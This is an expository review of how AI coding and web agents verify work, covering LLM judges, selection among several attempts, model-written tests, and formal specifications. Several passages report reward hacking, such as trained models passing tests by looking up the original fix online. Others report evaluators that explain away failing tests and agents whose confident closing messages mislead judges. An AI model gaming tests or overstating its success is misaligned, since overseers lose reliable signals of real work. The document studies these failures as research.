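Feedback from the two-step judge also helped an agent complete more tasks on VisualWebArena. It completed 54% with that feedback, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge, and 45% without feedback. A code reviewer could likewise list what a correct change must do before reading it, which might have kept attention on the Chromium setting in the qutebrowser case. Andrade and colleagues did not test this on code.

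Later measurements vary. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified 9–24% of runs on mobile phones. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general language models judged 292 web runs, 32% of which had succeeded. They were too strict, accepting only 35–65% of the successful runs. Of the runs they accepted, 77–89% had succeeded. These figures imply that they accepted about 2–9% of the failed runs. The judges saw a text version of the final page instead of screenshots, and may have rejected runs when the evidence was incomplete. Agreement bias therefore seems to depend on the evidence and the prompt as well as the model.

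The agent's own account can mislead a judge too. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete. On AppWorld, where agents write no such message, judges instead treated longer and more complex action sequences as a sign of success, and the best judge had an AUROC of only 0.54. A reviewer should probably see the resulting state rather than the agent's summary.

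### Choosing among several runs

An agent that makes several attempts at a task has to compare its own solutions. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which they rewrite missing functions in published research code, run the experiments and report the results. On 85 tasks with one missing function each, GPT-4o passed 35.3% in a single attempt and 48.2% in at least one of five attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 31.8% and 42.2%.

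A perfect selector would capture this whole gain. When the models chose among their own five solutions, they captured some of it but remained well below that level. The gap is only about 11 tasks for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude, and both models are from 2024, so the result is rough. The selection prompt also contained only the function's description and the five pieces of code. If it had included the output of the experiments, the models could at least have discarded code that crashed.

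In a more recent test, on paired implementations collected by Cuadron and Gupta, the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs. It usually gave both versions the same verdict. An agent that followed these verdicts and chose at random when they matched would pick the correct version about 58% of the time. Asking the reviewer to compare the two versions directly might work better, especially if it ran both on the same inputs and investigated any differences in output.

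## Tests and other checks written by agents

An agent without oracle tests can write its own check, such as a test file, a formal specification or a script that inspects a database. These checks catch most solutions that are obviously wrong, but they also reject many correct ones, often because the agent has mistaken a detail of one solution for a requirement of the task. On contest problems, models write correct programs far more often than correct formal specifications.

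### Why a check can be harder to write than a solution

The complexity argument depends on the check being given. A graph-colouring puzzle includes the rule that a colouring must satisfy, so the solver only has to find the colouring, whereas a coding agent also has to work out the rule from the request.

A check must accept every valid solution and reject all others, while an agent solving the task needs to find only one valid solution. Suppose the task is to produce a file listing all customers, sorted by name. The solver can separate the columns with commas or tabs without considering the choice. An agent writing the check has to recognise that both are fine, that a blank line at the end probably is too, and that a missing customer is not.

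An agent that checks only its own finished work has an easier job, because its check has to give the right verdict on just one solution. The check has to be right about many solutions when the agent compares several attempts or retries until one passes, or when the check is used to filter training data.

### Checks that reject correct work

*VerifierBench* tests the full requirement. An agent receives the instruction and environment of an existing task and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution, rather than solving the task itself. *VerifierBench* then runs this program on hidden cases.

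The 222 tasks come from six benchmarks. In 95, a solution is a set of calls to software tools. In 80, a solution changes a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system. The other 47 are repository bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 4,993 hidden cases, 1,566 are correct. These consist of one reference solution per task and variants that differ in presentation or method. The 3,427 wrong cases include unfinished, partial and slightly altered solutions, and 798 attempts to fool the check.

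Nineteen models wrote checks using the same scaffold. The score is the percentage of correct solutions a check accepts plus the percentage of wrong ones it rejects, minus 100. This rescales balanced accuracy so that a check that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect check scores 100.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
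| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The table includes the highest and lowest value of each rate. Every model generally rejected wrong solutions more reliably than it accepted correct ones, but eight models did the opposite on tool-call tasks. On average, the models' checks accepted 79% of correct solutions on tool-call tasks, 40% on repository tasks and 28% on tasks that change an environment.

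In the records analysed for nine models, 88–96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every case of their task, right or wrong. An agent that retried until such a check passed would never finish. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6 Astra's checks accepted all the correct cases on 55–61% of tasks, none on 31–34%, and some on the rest.

The benchmark's design partly explains these blocks. Many of the correct cases for a task are the same solution with slight variations, so a check that disallows one feature of that solution rejects them all. The check might still accept a correct solution without that feature, including the one the agent had in mind.

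The high rejection rates should also be interpreted cautiously. On the repository tasks, GPT-6 Astra's checks accepted 78% of correct patches and rejected 97.5% of wrong ones. When the same model reviewed finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's study, its verdicts were little better than chance. This is probably because *VerifierBench* uses wrong solutions that researchers constructed, for example by removing part of a correct one, while Cuadron and Gupta collected mistakes that an agent had failed to notice.

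The study does not report how often the same models solve the same tasks, so it does not measure the generation–verification gap. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62 would mean something different if the model solved 40% of these tasks than if it solved 90%.

Human developers write faulty checks too. The researchers started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the official checks had defects. They removed 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench because the software that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

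### Self-tests that share the check's mistake

The agents could test their checks before submitting them. One task was to submit a credit-card application for a bank customer and record a closure reason. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools, to reject unrelated changes to the customer's data. The list left out a read-only query that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the task's public tool list includes that query. As a result, the check rejected all nine correct cases.

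The agent had tried its check on a solution it considered correct. That solution left out the query too, so the trial could not have exposed the gap in the list. The trial also failed because the agent had used up its budget for running things in the environment, so the check could not replay the solution. The agent acknowledged that it had not finished confirming that a correct solution would pass, but submitted the check anyway.

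The researchers traced the mistakes in 16 faulty checks. In eight cases, no supposedly correct solution had passed the agent's trials. In the other eight, the trials succeeded, but only with solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. For one Django bug, GPT-6 Astra's check rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`. The reference fix edits an ordinary source file with that name, but the agent's trial patch edited a different file and so passed. In another scaffold, the same model's check protected only the test files. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones, so the `__init__.py` restriction was not needed to reject them.

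More reasoning did not help overall. Increasing GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high raised its score by 0.5 points in one scaffold and lowered it by 1.3 in the other. In the first scaffold, the agent ran out of its 20 program runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 tasks at low effort. On most of the customer-service tasks, it had used all its runs at high effort before it first wrote the check.

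Solving the task first may be a better use of those runs. On a task about exchanging earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 made the exchange, recorded the resulting state and compared candidates with it. This check was right on all 17 hidden cases. In a different scaffold, where its commands failed, the same model worked out the expected result without a successful run, and its check rejected all nine correct cases. This is only one example, and the scaffolds differed, but it suggests that how well an agent can write a check can depend on whether it can solve the task.

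The researchers recommend tracing every condition in a check to something the task requires, then trying a solution that varies a permitted detail. They also recommend saving some runs for the finished check and treating a trial that could not run as unresolved rather than failed. They have not tested whether this advice works.

### How strict model-written tests should be

Companies that train code models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they often use model-written tests to select model-written programs for training. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Cohere, examined how the strictness of this selection affects the trained model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, programs and tests. The researchers selected 70,000 programs in different ways, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection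 and compared the models on six programming benchmarks.

Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average score by three points. Requiring three or four lowered it again and removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems, probably because tests for those problems are wrong more often. Chen, Tao and colleagues also found no benefit from extra tests in program repair.

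Improving the tests helped more than adding more of them. In the simplest method, DeepSeek wrote tests from the problem description alone. The trained model gained three points when DeepSeek was also given a candidate program and the first tests, and was told to target edge cases. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidate programs would fail added another point.

Keeping programs that passed only 60–80% of their tests usually worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a relatively hard benchmark, lowering the pass mark to 70% raised the score by one point with the edge-case tests and reduced it by half a point with the simplest ones.

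Human experts then reviewed the simplest tests for 300 Python programs. They judged 21% of the test suites correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Some of those programs may still have been wrong, since the junior experts' tests could also miss faults. But the two sets of test results agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the simplest tests were a poor filter.

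Correctness still mattered for training. When both training sets covered the same problems, a model trained on programs that passed scored three points higher than one trained on programs that failed.

The lower pass mark suits training data, where one flawed example among 70,000 does little harm but losing the hard problems does significant harm. It would be a poor rule for an agent deciding whether to submit, because the 30% of tests that fail might include the only one that exposes a real bug.

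### Combining tests with reading

Model-written tests can also help choose among several attempts at one task. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, sampled 26 patches from it for each SWE-bench Verified task, and compared two ways of choosing among them.

One verifier ran the code. It kept the patches that did best on the repository's existing tests, then chose the one that passed the most new tests that a second trained agent had written for the bug. The other verifier was a smaller model trained on correct and incorrect runs. It read the task, the patch and the full record of the agent's work, and estimated the chance of success without running anything.

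| How the patch was chosen | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading the patch only | 37.6% |
| Reading the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% |
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Reading and running combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

Each method alone achieved about 30% of the possible gain, and combining them achieved 55%. The combined method used the reading verifier to shortlist patches, then ranked those patches with the tests and broke ties using the verifier's score.

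Ties were common because the new tests often could not distinguish right patches from wrong ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct fix because they had bugs themselves. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a right one. Using the tests to rank only the reader's shortlist raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it limited the harm from these misleading tests.

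The reading verifier had a different weakness. On one failed run, it paid most attention to passages where the agent announced success, including "Great! The fix works." Jain and colleagues take this, and the drop to 37.6% without the record, as evidence that the verifier relied on the agent's opinion. But the record also contains the output of commands the agent ran, which is evidence about the patch, so the drop doesn't show how much the opinions mattered.

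Writing more tests improved results more than generating more patches. Going from 16 patches to 21 raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less. Combining verifiers also helped DeepSWE, a stronger agent. Jain (2026) reports in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* that it resolved 42.2% of tasks in one attempt and 59% when combined verifiers selected from 16 attempts. The R2E-Gym verifiers were specially trained, so an agent that reviews its own work may gain less.

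### Has verification become the harder problem?

In June 2026 the Qwen Team argued in *The Verification Horizon* that coding agents now produce complex candidate solutions easily and that judging them reliably has become the harder problem, reversing the classical intuition that a solution is easier to check than to produce.

The argument is that people don't fully state what they want, so tests, scoring guides and model judges measure only a stand-in for it. Training against the stand-in makes this worse, because the model also learns to satisfy it in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. A verifier that was good enough for a weak generator is then no longer good enough for a stronger one.

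The Qwen Team found evidence of unstated intent in programming tasks built automatically from GitHub. Some descriptions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests passed only if the solution repeated a spelling mistake from the original code. The team had a model judge explore each repository and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them, then compared its verdicts with human labels. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives it found, was 91–95% on clarity but only 75–81% on whether the tests matched. It did best on matching when it also saw the original fix. F1 depends on how common each label is, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable, but the judge evidently had more trouble with the tests.

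The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. The team trained a Qwen model with tests as the reward and flagged runs that took shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. On three versions of SWE-bench, an average of 28.6% of the trained model's runs passed the tests but were flagged, so passing the tests had become a less reliable sign of good work. When training penalised flagged behaviour, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of runs that passed without a flag rose from 40% to 61%. This suggests that a better verifier can reduce reward hacking, at least the kinds it looks for, although runs that use shortcuts the monitor misses are still counted as honest successes.

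The team also asked models to choose the best of up to four software projects generated from the same description. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the project with the highest score on the original tests 70.4% of the time. Evaluators sometimes read the code without running it, repaired a bug before scoring the project, or explained away a failing test. Better instructions raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%.

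None of these experiments compares how well one model solves and verifies the same tasks, so they do not establish the reversal. The claim also applies a higher standard to verification, because it compares producing a *candidate* with *reliably* verifying one. Producing a solution that the person wants requires the same knowledge of their unstated wishes as verifying one does. But the solver has one advantage, because it can pick a conventional reading of the request and be right without knowing which other readings are acceptable.

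One way to test the claim would be to have one model solve and verify the same tasks, with requirements clear enough for people to agree on the right verdicts. If the model's checks kept removing most errors as generators improved, verification would be keeping up. If verification errors mostly disappeared once someone spelled out the requirements, the main difficulty would be stating the request. GPT-5's success at filtering olympiad solutions already counts against a version of the claim that covers all reasoning. For code, the reviews that Cuadron and Gupta collected had near-chance accuracy, which supports the claim.

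### Proofs and the specifications behind them

A proof checker is a sound verifier relative to a formal specification if it doesn't allow steps that assume a claim without proof. Verus, a proof tool for Rust, has an option that bans such steps. With a sound checker, the remaining uncertainty is whether the specification expresses what the person asked for.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measures both solving and specifying for the same models on the same problems, a comparison that *VerifierBench* lacks. Ten models each made one attempt at each of 1,006 contest problems in Rust. The code had to pass a set of tests. The specification had to accept all the correct outputs in those tests and reject a much larger set of wrong ones, and its conditions on the input had to match an expert's version. For the proofs, the models received the correct code and specification.

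| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

These problems state their requirements fully, so unstated intent can't explain why specifications were so much harder to write than code. Unfamiliarity explains some of the difference, because models see far more ordinary programs than Verus specifications in training. Adding the expert's specification to the problem description lowered GPT-5.5's code score from 97.5% to 84.5%. Models commonly copied specification-only number types into the executable code, which then failed. The results support the Qwen Team's claim as it applies to complete formal checks, but an agent can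 often judge one program without writing a complete specification.

The proof scores also don't show the limit of what agents can do. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 produced an accepted proof for 20.5% with ten independent attempts, and for 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair using the checker's error messages. In many of the experiments on short programs, independent attempts had matched or beaten repair. Repair may help more with proofs because they are longer and the checker can identify the step that fails. Xie and colleagues also built most of the benchmark with a coding agent based on an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The agent had example proofs, repeated access to the checker and some human help, but they discarded the problems that the agent and the experts could not finish in time.

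A specification can be too weak, so that a wrong program passes, or too strict, so that a right one fails. Weak specifications are easy to miss because the proof still succeeds. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the larger of two numbers, but whose specification only requires the result to be at least as large as the first. Papers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways when describing these errors. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification that is too weak unsound, while Xie and colleagues call it incomplete.

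Experts make these mistakes too. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in an earlier dataset, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. Xie and colleagues turned most of their specifications into programs and ran them on wrong outputs, which exposed 60 that were too weak. One, for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8, which are not valid positions. An agent can test its own specification the same way, by running it on answers that should fail.

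Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic test that needs no expert version. The proof checker must confirm that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification allows no output except the one the code produces. The specification for the larger of two numbers fails the second condition. A correct specification that deliberately allows several answers, such as any position of a repeated item, would also fail it, so the test can reject correct work, as an overly strict check does. The full benchmark has 2,389 problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, solved none in four attempts, though it had solved 76% of an older and simpler set.

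Code and specification can agree even when both are wrong. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that an error in a model's own specification can change the goal of the programming task that follows. If a model instead derives the specification from code that contains a bug, the specification may describe the bug, and the proof will succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) therefore warns against always treating a successful proof as success when the code itself may be wrong. To catch such errors, Zeng and colleagues have a model translate the specification back into ordinary language and ask the user to confirm that it describes what they wanted. In their experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place.
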